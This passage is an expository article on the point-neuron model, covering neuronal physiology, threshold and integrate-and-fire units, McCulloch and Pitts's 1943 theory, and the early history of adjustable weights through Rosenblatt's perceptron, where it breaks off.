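# The point-neuron model: from McCulloch and Pitts to active dendrites, and its use in AI forecasting

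## What it means to treat a neuron as a point

A point neuron is a mathematical model of a nerve cell that adds up all of the cell's inputs in a single place and produces an output that depends only on the total. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on long, branching extensions, at very different distances from the place where the output starts. A point neuron leaves out both the branches and the distances. Neuroscientists use such models to simulate large networks because they take little computing power to run. Engineers use them even more. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of what artificial intelligence might borrow from real neurons, states that modern AI systems rely "almost exclusively" on the point-neuron model.

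Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much is lost by treating a neuron as a point. The question now also matters to people who estimate the brain's computing power, because they need some picture of what a single neuron does.

### One signal, from synapse to axon

A typical neuron has three parts. The dendrites are branches that collect signals from other cells. The soma is the cell body, where those signals come together. The axon is a thin fibre that carries the neuron's output away, sometimes over several centimetres. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues write in *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook on mathematical models of neurons, that a neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others.

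Every neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −65 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside. Signals are departures from this resting value.

When neuron A fires, an electrical pulse runs down its axon to a synapse, the junction where the axon comes very close to a dendrite (or the soma) of neuron B. At the most common type of synapse, a tiny gap separates the two cells, and the pulse causes the end of the axon to release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, into the gap. Receptors on B detect the chemical and open channels in B's membrane. Ions flow through these channels and change B's voltage at that spot. This change is called the postsynaptic potential. An excitatory postsynaptic potential (EPSP) raises the voltage and brings B closer to firing, while an inhibitory postsynaptic potential (IPSP) lowers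 it. Inhibitory synapses can also act without changing the voltage, by opening channels that let current from other synapses leak away. Physiologists call this effect shunting.

The postsynaptic potential then spreads along the dendrite to the soma and on to the axon initial segment, the first stretch of the axon, where the neuron's own pulses usually begin. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) describes how a passively spreading signal shrinks and slows on the way, because the dendrite leaks current through its membrane and resists the flow along its length. If enough EPSPs overlap at the initial segment, the voltage there crosses a threshold and B fires an action potential, or spike. This pulse of about 100 mV lasts one or two milliseconds and keeps its form as it travels down the axon to the synapses at the far end, where it starts the same process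 in other cells.

A single input rarely makes a neuron fire. Gerstner and colleagues put one excitatory postsynaptic potential at around 1 mV and the threshold at 20 to 30 mV above rest, so some 20 to 50 input spikes have to arrive within a short time. While only a few spikes are coming in, the voltage is roughly the sum of the separate postsynaptic potentials. This near-additivity is the main physiological reason for thinking that a sum might describe a neuron fairly well. Isolated spikes from one neuron all look alike, so only their number and timing carry information, and a model can treat each spike as an event that either happens or does not.

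### The formula, and an input that moves

Written as a formula, the point neuron is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ)

Each x is the activity of one input, for instance 1 if the sending neuron has just fired and 0 if it has not. Each w is a weight, the strength of that input's effect, which is positive for an excitatory synapse and negative for an inhibitory one. The threshold is θ, and the function f turns the expression in brackets into the output y. In the simplest version, f gives 1 (a spike) when that expression is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

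For example, a neuron might have three inputs and a threshold of 4, in arbitrary units. Inputs 1 and 2 are excitatory, with weights of 3 and 5, and input 3 is inhibitory, with a weight of −5. Input 1 alone gives 3 − 4 = −1, so the neuron doesn't fire. It fires with input 2 alone, which gives 5 − 4 = 1, and with inputs 1 and 2 together, which give 8 − 4 = 4. When all three are active, the result is 3 + 5 − 5 − 4 = −1, so the inhibitory input keeps the neuron from firing.

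Moving input 3 from one dendrite to another doesn't change the calculation, because the formula has no term for a synapse's location. In a real cell the move could matter a great deal. Stingl and colleagues point out that inhibition on one dendritic branch can wipe out an excitatory signal on that branch and leave a signal on another branch largely intact. In an idealised case, inputs 1 and 2 sit on separate branches, and input 3 cancels only what arrives on its own branch. If input 3 is next to input 1, only input 2 remains, which gives 5 − 4 = 1, and the cell fires. If it is next to input 2, only input 1 remains, and the cell is silent because 3 − 4 = −1. Under the formula, the cell is silent in both cases.

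Even if a modeller chooses new weights for each placement of the synapses, the formula can fail with four inputs. For example, a cell might have two branches, each with one excitatory synapse that can fire the cell by itself and one inhibitory synapse that cancels only its neighbour. The cell fires when excitation on one branch coincides with inhibition on the other, and stays silent when both are on the same branch. These pairings give two firing cases and two silent cases. The weights in the two firing cases add up to the same total as those in the two silent cases, because each total includes all four weights exactly once. But the formula would need the firing total to be at least twice the threshold and the silent total to be less than twice the threshold, which no choice of weights can achieve.

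A smaller weight can account for a synapse's distance from the soma if the synapse's effect is fixed, but it cannot in general account for inputs that change one another's effects locally. Only experiments can show how often real neurons depend on such local interactions.

### Three models under one name

People use "point neuron" for at least three models, which differ in how they handle time and output.

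The binary threshold unit, worked through above, outputs 0 or 1 and operates in discrete time steps. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced it in 1943 and showed that networks of such units can carry out logical operations. A threshold unit has no memory of its own, so an input counts only in the step in which it arrives.

An integrate-and-fire neuron keeps a running voltage instead. Its standard form comes from a simple electrical circuit, which the section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* of the same textbook derives step by step. The cell membrane is a good insulator, so charge that enters the cell accumulates on it as on a capacitor, with capacitance C. The insulation is imperfect, so some charge also leaks out, as if through a resistor R. An incoming current I(t) therefore splits into a leaking part, (u − u₀)/R, and a charging part, C du/dt, where u is the membrane potential and u₀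 its resting value. Multiplying through by R, and writing τ for the product RC, gives the leaky equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R I(t)

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away in proportion to the input. The time constant τ sets how quickly the effect of an input decays, and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. At that value, a deflection of 1 mV decays to 0.37 mV after 10 milliseconds and to 0.14 mV after 20. Two inputs that each raise the voltage by 1 mV therefore raise it by 2 mV if they arrive together, but by at most 1.14 mV if they arrive 20 milliseconds apart.

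The equation alone never produces a spike, so the modeller adds a rule that records a spike and resets u to a lower value whenever u reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 mV above rest, the reset returns the cell to rest, and a steady current would hold the voltage at 30 mV above rest if there were no reset. The voltage climbs as 30(1 − e^(−t/τ)) and reaches 20 mV after τ ln 3, or about 11 milliseconds. It then resets and climbs again, producing about 90 spikes a second. The neuron would never fire if the current could only hold the voltage at 19 mV above rest.

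Accounts of this model usually begin with a 1907 paper by the French physiologist Louis Lapicque. Abbott (1999), in *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)*, credits him with the whole model, including the threshold and the reset. Brunel and van Rossum (2007), in *Lapicque's 1907 paper*, disagree, writing that Lapicque's study is "actually not about integrate-and-fire models".

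Lapicque wanted to know how strong and how long an electrical stimulus must be to excite a nerve. He applied short pulses to the sciatic nerve of a frog, which drives the leg muscle. He timed the pulses with a gun, whose bullet closed the circuit at one wire and broke it at a second further along, so the distance between the wires set the length of the pulse. For each length he looked for the lowest voltage that excited the nerve, presumably by watching for the leg to move. He then compared the results with a model of the membrane as a leaky capacitor. The model did not fit them very well, but it gave him an explanation of the time constant, which is the product of the membrane's capacitance and resistance. Capacitance grows with the area of membrane and resistance falls with it, so the time constant stays the same however much of the nerve the electrodes excite.

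That accounts for the leak in the model, but according to Brunel and van Rossum, Lapicque offered no hypothesis about how excitation produces a spike or how the membrane resets afterwards. They find similar models in A. V. Hill's work from 1936, but date the first proper definition and analysis to the 1960s, when Richard Stein studied a leaky version with random excitatory and inhibitory inputs (1965). As far as they can tell, the name first appeared in print in a 1972 paper by Bruce Knight. Their account looks more reliable than Abbott's, because they translated Lapicque's paper into English, as *Quantitative investigations of electrical nerve excitation treated as polarization*, whereas Abbott's two-page note quotes no passage in which Lapicque describes a reset.

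Machine learning mostly uses a graded unit. It computes the same weighted sum as the threshold unit, but f returns a number on a continuous scale. Hu and colleagues give two common choices for f. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid maps any value to a number between 0 and 1. For the three-input neuron above, the outputs are as follows.

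| Active inputs | Weighted sum − θ | Threshold unit | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A graded unit has no spikes and no membrane voltage that decays over time. Modellers often interpret its output as a firing rate, which is a reasonable analogy when neurons encode information in their firing rate but a poor one when they encode it in the exact timing of spikes.

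### Detail in time without extent in space

Some point-neuron models are very detailed. *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?* (Brette, 2015) reviews models with no dendrites or axon, including the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic description of how sodium and potassium currents generate an action potential. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations produce the spike themselves, so the model needs no separate rule for when to spike. Other models in the review include adaptation, a change in a neuron's responsiveness as it keeps firing. All of them still use a single voltage for the entire cell, and their inputs have no location.

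Brette sees two ways to justify treating a neuron as a point. The first is to claim that the voltage really is the same everywhere in the neuron. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley made this true in their experiments on the squid giant axon by threading a wire along the inside of the axon, which short-circuited any voltage differences along its length. In neurons with small dendritic trees, it may be roughly true without a wire. Brette considers the argument fairly weak even there, because rapid signals fade over shorter distances than slow ones, and active channels and synapses can create large voltage differences between neighbouring stretches of a dendrite.

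Alternatively, the single voltage can represent the voltage at one location, generally the soma, and the modeller tunes the other quantities to make up for the missing branches. The model then summarises how the neuron responds to input, and the right test is whether it predicts the neuron's spikes. Brette argues that all single-compartment models, including Hodgkin–Huxley, are of this kind. To refute such a model, a critic has to show that leaving out the dendrites makes its predictions wrong, not just that real neurons have dendrites.

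### A point, a passive tree or an active tree

Neuroscientists have worked with three models of the neuron. In the simplest, the neuron is a point, and where an input arrives has no effect. In another, it is a passive tree whose dendrites conduct signals and weaken them, like leaky cables, but never amplify them. Wilfrid Rall used the cable equation to work out how an input's location matters in such a tree.

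The remaining picture is an active tree, whose dendrites contain their own voltage-dependent channels. These channels can boost a signal or set off a dendritic spike, an electrical event that starts in the branch. Two inputs that are each too weak to trigger a spike may trigger one together, and the response is then much larger than the sum of the responses each would produce alone. Hu and colleagues, who favour this picture, describe dendrites as semi-independent subunits within a neuron. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how large the subunits are, with proposals ranging from whole regions of the tree to single spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit.

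Comparisons between brains and computers usually measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines a floating-point operation as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The three-input neuron above takes six operations before applying f: three multiplications, two additions and one subtraction. Repeating these 1,000 times a second takes 6,000 FLOP/s. Carlsmith asks how many such operations a computer would need to do the same tasks as the brain, without assuming that the brain itself performs them.

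Anyone who makes that comparison by modelling neurons has to decide how many operations each neuron needs. A point neuron needs about two per input at each step. If a neuron's branches do substantial processing of their own, imitating it may take a small network, and the estimate for the whole brain could rise accordingly.

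## The case for the threshold unit in McCulloch and Pitts's paper of 1943

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) developed the threshold unit in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* to explain reasoning by showing how a network of neurons could carry out logical inferences. They needed a neuron simple enough for its firing to stand for a statement that is either true or false. They knew that real neurons were more complicated, but spent a good part of the paper arguing that the complications did not affect their conclusions.

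### From differential equations to propositions

Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, describes a lively community of biophysicists who were working on mathematical models of neural networks before 1943. Much of this work took place in Nicolas Rashevsky's group at the University of Chicago. Rashevsky was a physicist who wanted biology to have a mathematical branch, as physics does.

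Rashevsky treated nervous activity as a continuous quantity. He represented the effect of incoming nerve fibres by two variables, one excitatory and one inhibitory, which together determined how often the next fibre fired. His colleague Alston Householder studied networks under constant stimulation and assumed that each fibre settles at a level of activity that rises linearly with its stimulus. Walter Pitts, a self-taught teenager who attended classes at Chicago without enrolling, extended this work to networks that had not yet settled. To simplify the mathematics, he assumed that every fibre in a circuit takes the same time to transmit a signal, including the delay at the synapse. He also asked how to construct a network that would produce a given pattern of activity.

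Critics objected that such models had little to do with living cells. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) quotes Rashevsky's reply at length. He said that physicists study "material points" and "ideal fluids" even though neither exists in nature. Their results still apply, within limits, to real things that share some properties with the ideal ones. He thought biologists should likewise begin with a highly simplified cell and approach the real one by stages.

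Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, wanted to explain how a brain can know anything. By his later account, he tried in the 1920s to break thought down into "psychons", mental events so simple that each either happens or does not. Around 1929 it occurred to him that the all-or-none impulses of neurons might be these events.

For example, suppose a neuron fires if and only if neurons A and B both fired a moment earlier. When it fires, the statement "A and B both fired a moment ago" is true, and when it doesn't, the statement is false. The connections between neurons correspond to logical relations between statements. This scheme works for single impulses but not for Rashevsky's variable, the frequency of impulses, which comes in degrees.

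McCulloch also thought the impulses had meanings of their own, which would make a theory of nets a theory of the mind. Piccinini considers that inference dubious at best, but the mathematical results don't depend on it.

McCulloch lacked the mathematics to develop the idea, especially for closed loops of neurons, in which an event seemed to be among its own causes. He met Pitts in Chicago around the end of 1941, and Pitts soon moved in with McCulloch's family. Their paper appeared in December 1943 in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which Rashevsky had founded. It kept Rashevsky's method of idealisation but replaced his differential equations with logic.

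### Five assumptions and no dendrites

McCulloch and Pitts list five physical assumptions, which in simpler words are as follows.

1. A neuron either fires or does not fire.
2. A neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a very short period. The number does not depend on the neuron's previous activity or on the synapses' "position on the neuron".
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at synapses.
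4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the net does not change.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that the structure of real nets changes, and they attributed learning to lasting changes in it. They also knew that a neuron's previous activity affects how easily it fires. In their review of the physiology, they wrote that after firing, a neuron cannot fire again for a moment, then sometimes becomes unusually excitable, and then becomes less excitable than normal.

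McCulloch and Pitts assume that inhibition blocks a neuron completely. They state that experiments had not yet settled whether it does this or only makes the neuron harder to excite, and they promise to show that the choice does not matter. Piccinini writes that they admitted the assumption to be false, but their wording is more cautious than that.

McCulloch and Pitts gave a physiological argument for their assumption about delays. Impulses travel at less than one metre per second in thin axons and at more than 150 in thick ones. Since thin axons are usually short and thick ones usually long, they concluded that travel time makes little difference to when impulses arrive. The assumption was also essential to the theory because, as Piccinini explains, it let McCulloch and Pitts divide time into equal steps, with the events of each step affecting only the next, and so describe a net with logical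 formulas.

McCulloch and Pitts leave the position of synapses out of their model, but their claim that it makes no difference fits poorly with their own account of real neurons. They write that a neuron fires when impulses arrive at enough "neighboring synapses", which suggests that synapses far apart might not combine in the same way. They also consider whether an inhibitory synapse might release a substance that raises the whole neuron's threshold, or might sit where its local disturbance counteracts the effect of the excitatory synapses. They prefer the local explanation because position was already known to have such effects when experimenters stimulated nerves electrically.

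McCulloch and Pitts open by describing a neuron as a soma and an axon, with synapses "always between the axon of one neuron and the soma of another". The word "dendrite" does not occur in the paper. If every synapse sat on a compact cell body, differences in position might well be negligible, so this description makes the omission of position look smaller than it was. Abraham counts the axon-to-soma claim among the generally accepted assumptions of the time. But anatomists had long described axons that end on dendrites, and McCulloch, who had spent years tracing connections in the cortex, almost certainly knew of them.

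### What a net can express

McCulloch and Pitts's main results concern how to work out what a given net does and how to find a net that behaves in a given way. Both problems are simplest for nets without closed loops, which they call "circles".

Theorem I solves the problem of describing a given net. A neuron fires at time t if no inhibitory input fired at t − 1 and enough excitatory synapses were active at t − 1 to exceed its threshold. McCulloch and Pitts write this condition as a logical formula for every neuron that receives input from others. They then replace each input in a formula with the formula for the neuron that supplies it, and repeat this until only the net's outside inputs remain. The process ends because tracing inputs backward through a net without circles never returns to the same neuron.

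Their unit differs slightly from the weighted sum in the previous section. One neuron can make several synapses on another, and the number of synapses serves as a whole-number weight. An active inhibitory synapse in the 1943 model prevents the neuron from firing no matter how much excitation it receives, whereas enough excitation can outweigh a negative weight in a weighted sum.

Theorem II solves the problem of construction by showing that four basic arrangements of neurons are enough to build a net for every formula of the permitted kind. In the paper's diagrams, a neuron needs two active excitatory synapses to fire.

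- **Delay:** neuron 1 makes two synapses on neuron 2, which repeats its signal one step later.
- **Or:** neurons 1 and 2 each make two synapses on neuron 3, so either can fire it.
- **And:** neurons 1 and 2 each make one synapse on neuron 3, so both have to fire.
- **And not:** neuron 1 makes two excitatory synapses on neuron 3 and neuron 2 makes an inhibitory one, so neuron 3 fires if neuron 1 fired and neuron 2 did not.

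A designer starts with the innermost part of a formula, builds an arrangement of threshold units that computes it, and feeds the output into the arrangement for the next part. Engineers now call such arrangements logic gates.

A net of this kind can realise any combination of "and", "or" and "not" that refers to a fixed number of past time steps, with one restriction, which Theorem III makes precise. The combination must be false when all its component statements are false, because a neuron in these nets cannot fire without input. A neuron therefore cannot fire simply because another neuron was silent.

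### Heat from a cold object

The paper's worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and then withdraws can produce a feeling of heat, whereas one that stays longer feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts let neuron 1 be a receptor for heat and neuron 2 a receptor for cold. Neurons 3 and 4 produce the sensations of heat and cold. For simplicity, the cold receptor has to fire in two successive steps to cause a sensation of cold. Writing N₃(t) for "neuron 3 fires at time t", the requirements are

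N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

A sensation of heat follows either a signal from the heat receptor or a cold signal that has just stopped. A sensation of cold follows two cold signals in a row.

The net needs two extra neurons, a and b. Neuron a repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late. Neuron 4 fires if a and the cold receptor both fired in the previous step, which happens only when the cold receptor has fired two steps in a row. Neuron b fires if a fired in the previous step and the cold receptor did not. Neuron 3 fires if b or the heat receptor fired in the previous step. The table gives the steps at which each neuron fires after a touch that begins at step 0.

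| Neuron | Touch lasting one step | Touch lasting two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cold receptor (2) | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| b | 2 | 3 |
| Cold sensation (4) | never | 2 |
| Heat sensation (3) | 3 | 4 |

The brief touch produces heat and no cold, as it should. But the longer touch produces cold at step 2 and then heat at step 4, although McCulloch and Pitts wanted only cold. The formula for N₃ contains a slip, since it makes neuron 3 fire whenever a cold signal stops, however long the signal lasted.

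Adding a neuron c that repeats a's signal one step later and inhibits b corrects this. Neuron b then fires only after a cold signal with no other cold signal in the step before or after it, so the longer touch produces no sensation of heat.

McCulloch and Pitts noted that different nets could produce the same illusion if the receptors behaved differently, and they did not claim to have found the circuit behind it. They meant the example to show that what a person perceives depends on the structure of the net between the senses and the sensation.

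### Why physiological detail might not matter

McCulloch and Pitts also defend their simplifications by adding neurons. They call two laws of neural behaviour equivalent if any formula that a net can realise under one law can also be realised under the other, perhaps by a different net and with a longer delay. They then show that a net of simple neurons can reproduce each of several known complications.

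Theorem IV deals with "relative" inhibition, in which an active inhibitory synapse raises the neuron's threshold instead of blocking the neuron outright, as absolute inhibition does. For example, either neuron 2 or neuron 3 alone might be able to fire neuron 4, but when inhibitory neuron 1 is active, both are needed. Three neurons with absolute inhibition can produce the same behavior. One fires if 2 or 3 is active and 1 is silent, another fires if 2 and 3 are both active, and the last fires if either of these did. The output comes one step later, which is easy to see in the modern notation that Kay (2001) gives for the paper's formulas in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*.

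Theorem VI deals with temporal summation, in which a neuron adds up impulses that arrive at different times. A single threshold unit lacks the memory to do this, but a net can supply it. Suppose a cell should fire when a particular input has fired in two successive steps. The input can reach the cell both directly and through an extra neuron that delays the signal by one step. The delayed first impulse then arrives at the same time as the second, so the cell only has to add signals that arrive together.

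Theorem VI turned out to matter more than McCulloch and Pitts expected. They believed that a neuron could combine impulses only within a quarter of a millisecond, and that summation over longer intervals was "impossible for single neurons". Real neurons have a membrane time constant of around 10 milliseconds, so they combine inputs over a far longer period. The mistake doesn't undermine their theory, because the theorem shows that a net of memoryless units can imitate a cell with a memory.

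McCulloch and Pitts use similar constructions for learning and for extinction, their term for the drop in excitability after a neuron fires. For learning, a loop of neurons that keeps firing replaces a synapse that has become effective. They did not believe that brains learn this way: "Neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." They describe learning as an enduring change that survives sleep, convulsions and coma.

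This argument defends the threshold unit better than a claim of realism would have. If a physiologist finds that inhibition comes in degrees, or that neurons add up inputs over 10 milliseconds, the modeller has to draw a different net of simple units to match the brain, but the theory still holds. To refute it, a critic would need to find a neuron whose behaviour no such net could reproduce.

The argument also extends to dendrites, although none of the equivalence theorems refers to the position of synapses. No single threshold unit can reproduce the two-branch cell from the previous section, but a network of three can. The cell's rule is "excitation without inhibition on branch 1, or excitation without inhibition on branch 2", which satisfies the condition of Theorem III. The network needs one "and not" unit for each branch and an "or" unit that receives their outputs.

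### How many units the defence requires

In that example, three units replace one cell. The equivalence theorems show that a suitable net exists, but they set no limit on its size, and the paper's constructions can require many units.

Extinction is the clearest case. Suppose a neuron's threshold stays raised for M steps after it fires. McCulloch and Pitts add M separate circuits containing 1, 2, 3 and so on up to M neurons, each of which leads back to the original neuron and inhibits it at the right moment. If recovery takes ten steps, each original neuron needs 55 extra ones. A single chain of ten neurons, each with its own inhibitory synapses on the original, would do the same job with fewer neurons. Even this design relies on relative inhibition, and would need more neurons if only absolute inhibition were available.

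Temporal summation also requires many extra neurons. McCulloch and Pitts put the synaptic delay at a little over half a millisecond, so a memory of 10 milliseconds covers nearly 20 steps. By their method, each neuron would need a chain of nearly 20 others to pass on delayed copies of its signal. One chain could serve all the cells that the neuron contacts, but the net would still grow almost twentyfold.

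Reproducing a cell that responds to its inputs in an arbitrary way can take far more units. One general method is to build a separate unit for each pattern of inputs that should fire the cell, and to connect these units to an "or" unit. With 10 inputs there are 1,023 patterns in which at least one input is active, and with 20 inputs there are more than a million. A better-designed net can often use far fewer units, but the theorems don't guarantee that such a net exists.

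McCulloch thought that a real neuron could do more than his unit. According to Kay, he readily admitted that he and Pitts had made their neurons as impoverished as possible. He also pointed out that real neurons can compute any Boolean function of their inputs, and many other functions. A Boolean function is any rule that assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each pattern of 0s and 1s, including the two-branch rule that a single threshold unit cannot compute. Taken at face value, his remark means that it could take many units to replace one real neuron.

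None of this was a problem for the 1943 paper. McCulloch and Pitts wanted to know whether nets of neurons could embody logical reasoning, and for that it was enough that a suitable net existed. The size of the net matters when someone estimates a brain's computing power from its number of neurons. Two kinds of neuron can be equivalent in McCulloch and Pitts's sense even if it takes a thousand of one to replace one of the other.

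McCulloch and Pitts's defence also covers only behaviour that fits their scheme of separate time steps and all-or-none signals. For instance, they round a varying threshold to the nearest whole number of synapses. Their replacement nets may respond later than the originals, so they limit their claims to purposes for which the exact time taken by the whole net is not crucial.

### Turing machines and finite automata

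Many later writers credit McCulloch and Pitts with a stronger result, that their nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that follows a finite set of rules while reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. By the standard definition, something is computable if a Turing machine can compute it. Piccinini quotes a version of the claim about McCulloch and Pitts from a 2000 article by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Idan Segev, and finds two errors in it.

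McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net could match a Turing machine if it had a tape, scanners to read it and the means to operate it. Without that equipment, they expected even a net with circles to compute only some of the numbers that a Turing machine can. Their paper contains no proof that nets match Turing machines. They discuss computation in only one short passage, where they call several results "easily shown" but do not show them.

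The difference is due to memory. A net of n threshold units has at most 2ⁿ different patterns of activity, so it can distinguish at most that many histories of input. No fixed net can check whether an arbitrarily long series of signals contains equal numbers of two kinds, because the difference between the two counts can grow too large for the net's patterns to represent. A Turing machine can do this because it can always use more tape. No physical computer has unlimited tape either, so this limit is hardly an objection to the nets as a model of the brain.

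McCulloch helped spread the misunderstanding. In a 1948 letter that Piccinini quotes, he claimed the paper had shown that such nets could compute any computable number.

In work published in 1956, the mathematician Stephen Kleene established what the nets can do. He found the paper's treatment of circles obscure and thought he had found a counterexample to part of it, so he started afresh. He defined a class of input patterns called regular events and proved that McCulloch–Pitts nets can recognise them. He also introduced finite automata, devices that have a fixed number of internal states and whose next state depends on the current state and the input, and showed that the nets are equivalent to them in computing power. Finite automata later became one of the basic tools of computer science.

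### Who took up the theory

The theory had little effect on the people who studied real neurons. Jerome Lettvin, a close friend of Pitts who became a neurophysiologist, wrote in 1989 that neurology and neurobiology "ignored the structure, the message, and the form" of the theory. He added that it instead inspired those who went on to pursue artificial intelligence. Piccinini, who points out factual errors by Lettvin elsewhere, agrees with him here and suggests that physiologists ignored the theory because it made no predictions they could test in the laboratory. McCulloch and Pitts themselves made no direct use of it in their later experimental work.

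Mathematical biologists were more receptive at first. Abraham reports that two years after the paper appeared, Rashevsky judged it closer to experimental observation than some of his own earlier work. By 1960 he considered logic a better tool than differential equations for describing neurons. Many others disagreed. Piccinini writes that mathematically inclined neuroscientists went back to differential equations after 1943.

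The paper's most influential early reader was the mathematician John von Neumann. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, of June 1945, set out the design of an electronic computer that would hold its instructions and data in the same memory. The draft's only citation is to McCulloch and Pitts, according to a historical column in Communications of the ACM. Von Neumann used their idealised neurons to describe the machine's circuits without committing to particular electrical parts.

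The analogy worked because the simplified neuron was easy to build. Von Neumann observed that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could imitate it, and that a tube could react in about a microsecond, compared with about a millisecond for a neuron. But the mathematician Calvin Mooers, who belonged to a team planning a computer for the US Navy, recalled a meeting at which von Neumann launched into a discussion of computer design in neural symbols. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, Mooers felt that the team wasn't ready for it and would have followed more easily in the language of electronics.

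Building circuits from simple logical units nevertheless became part of computer design. Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, trace both digital computers and artificial neural networks back to the 1943 paper. Before networks of the paper's units could learn from examples, researchers had to find a way to adjust the strengths of the connections between them.

Von Neumann's neuron was even simpler than McCulloch and Pitts's. He wrote that he would follow them in ignoring "the more complicated aspects of neuron functioning", and he gave thresholds as his first example. But thresholds were central to the 1943 model. In von Neumann's basic version, a stimulus at one excitatory synapse is enough to fire the neuron, and he used thresholds of two or three only when they were convenient. McCulloch and Pitts had stated that no experimenter had ever seen a single synapse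 fire a neuron. He also listed temporal summation, relative inhibition and the after-effects of stimulation on the threshold, followed by "etc." He did not mention dendrites or the position of synapses, which were already missing from the 1943 model.

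## How connections between units became adjustable weights

In the nets of 1943, the designer chose the strength of each connection in advance, as a whole number of synapses. In today's artificial networks, a training procedure sets the weights, which can be fractional.

People who compare artificial networks with brains often match one weight to one synapse. This idea began as a proposal about how brains learn and became precise around 1960, when researchers built machines whose memory consisted of adjustable numbers.

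### Learning at the synapse

McCulloch and Pitts's theory needed nets that never change, but they also suggested how a synapse might form. They supposed that some axon endings cannot at first excite the next neuron. If such an ending is active when the next neuron fires, it becomes an ordinary synapse and can excite that neuron from then on. For example, suppose neuron 2 can fire neuron 3 but neuron 1 cannot. Once neurons 1 and 2 have fired together, neuron 1 by itself can fire neuron 3, much as a dog comes to salivate at a bell that has rung at mealtimes. Such a synapse either works or doesn't, so it records a single yes-or-no fact.

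The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb made a similar proposal, now named after him, in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He suggested that when cell A repeatedly or persistently helps to fire cell B, some growth or metabolic change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. Because the change builds up with repetition, the strength of a connection can take many values.

Hebb put this in words, and later modellers turned it into equations. A common version is

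change in w = η × x × y

where x is the activity of A, y is the activity of B, and η is a small number called the learning rate. If η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 whenever both cells fire together and otherwise stays the same. Under this rule a weight never falls, so every busy connection eventually becomes strong. The rule also makes no reference to a task, so nothing in it pushes the network towards correct answers. A set of university course notes, *From McCulloch-Pitts to Backpropagation*, lists stability and the use of the rule for specific tasks among the problems that Hebb left open.

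Hebb's proposal concerns the strength of the connection between two cells. A network with one weight per pair of cells fits that proposal, but if cell A makes five synapses on cell B, the single weight represents all five.

### From a value for each cell to a value for each connection

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, drew much of his inspiration from Hebb but complained that Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) was his attempt to supply one. He was also dissatisfied with the logical nets of McCulloch, Pitts and their successors, which depended on exact wiring and timing. He thought real brains were so different that no refinement of those nets could explain them, so he assumed that the connections were largely random and used probability theory instead of logic.

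A simple perceptron has three stages. The experimenter shows a pattern to a "retina" of sensory points. Each association cell is a threshold unit that receives excitatory and inhibitory signals from a random set of these points. The association cells send signals to response units, which compete until one suppresses the others.

In Rosenblatt's 1958 model, learning changes a number belonging to each association cell, which he called the cell's value. A cell with a high value has a stronger effect on every response unit it contacts. He left the physical interpretation open, suggesting that the value might be the size or frequency of the cell's impulses, their delay, or their chance of getting through, and he thought it probably depended on the cell's metabolism and membrane. In the simplest version, a cell gains one unit of value for each unit of time it is active. In another version, active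 cells gain value at the expense of inactive ones, as if they were competing for a limited supply of nutrients.

A single value for each cell is a problem when the cell contacts several response units. Suppose one response means "round" and another means "large", and the perceptron is learning to classify a small circle. Training should strengthen an active cell's effect on "round" and weaken its effect on "large", but a single value cannot rise and fall at the same time. Rosenblatt's most efficient design, in which training could lower values as well as raise them, worked properly only if each response unit had a separate set of association cells. Each cell then influenced only one response unit, so it made no difference whether the value belonged to the cell or to the connection.

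Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, gave each connection its own value. He defined the memory of a network as the values of all its variable connections at a given time. If 1,000 association cells each contact ten response units, the 1958 scheme has 1,000 adjustable numbers and the 1962 scheme has 10,000. The unit hardly changed, and Rosenblatt described it as a direct descendant of McCulloch and Pitts's neuron.

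Rosenblatt's 1962 definition also gives each connection a transmission time. One chapter of the book covers networks in which these times vary, but in simple perceptrons they are all the same, and he usually set them to zero. That left a connection's value as the only number needed to describe it.

### The perceptron rule

Rosenblatt's 1962 book includes a training procedure that he called error correction. If the response is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the values of the active connections change in the direction that reduces the error. In modern notation, with an adjustable threshold as well, the rule is

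new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

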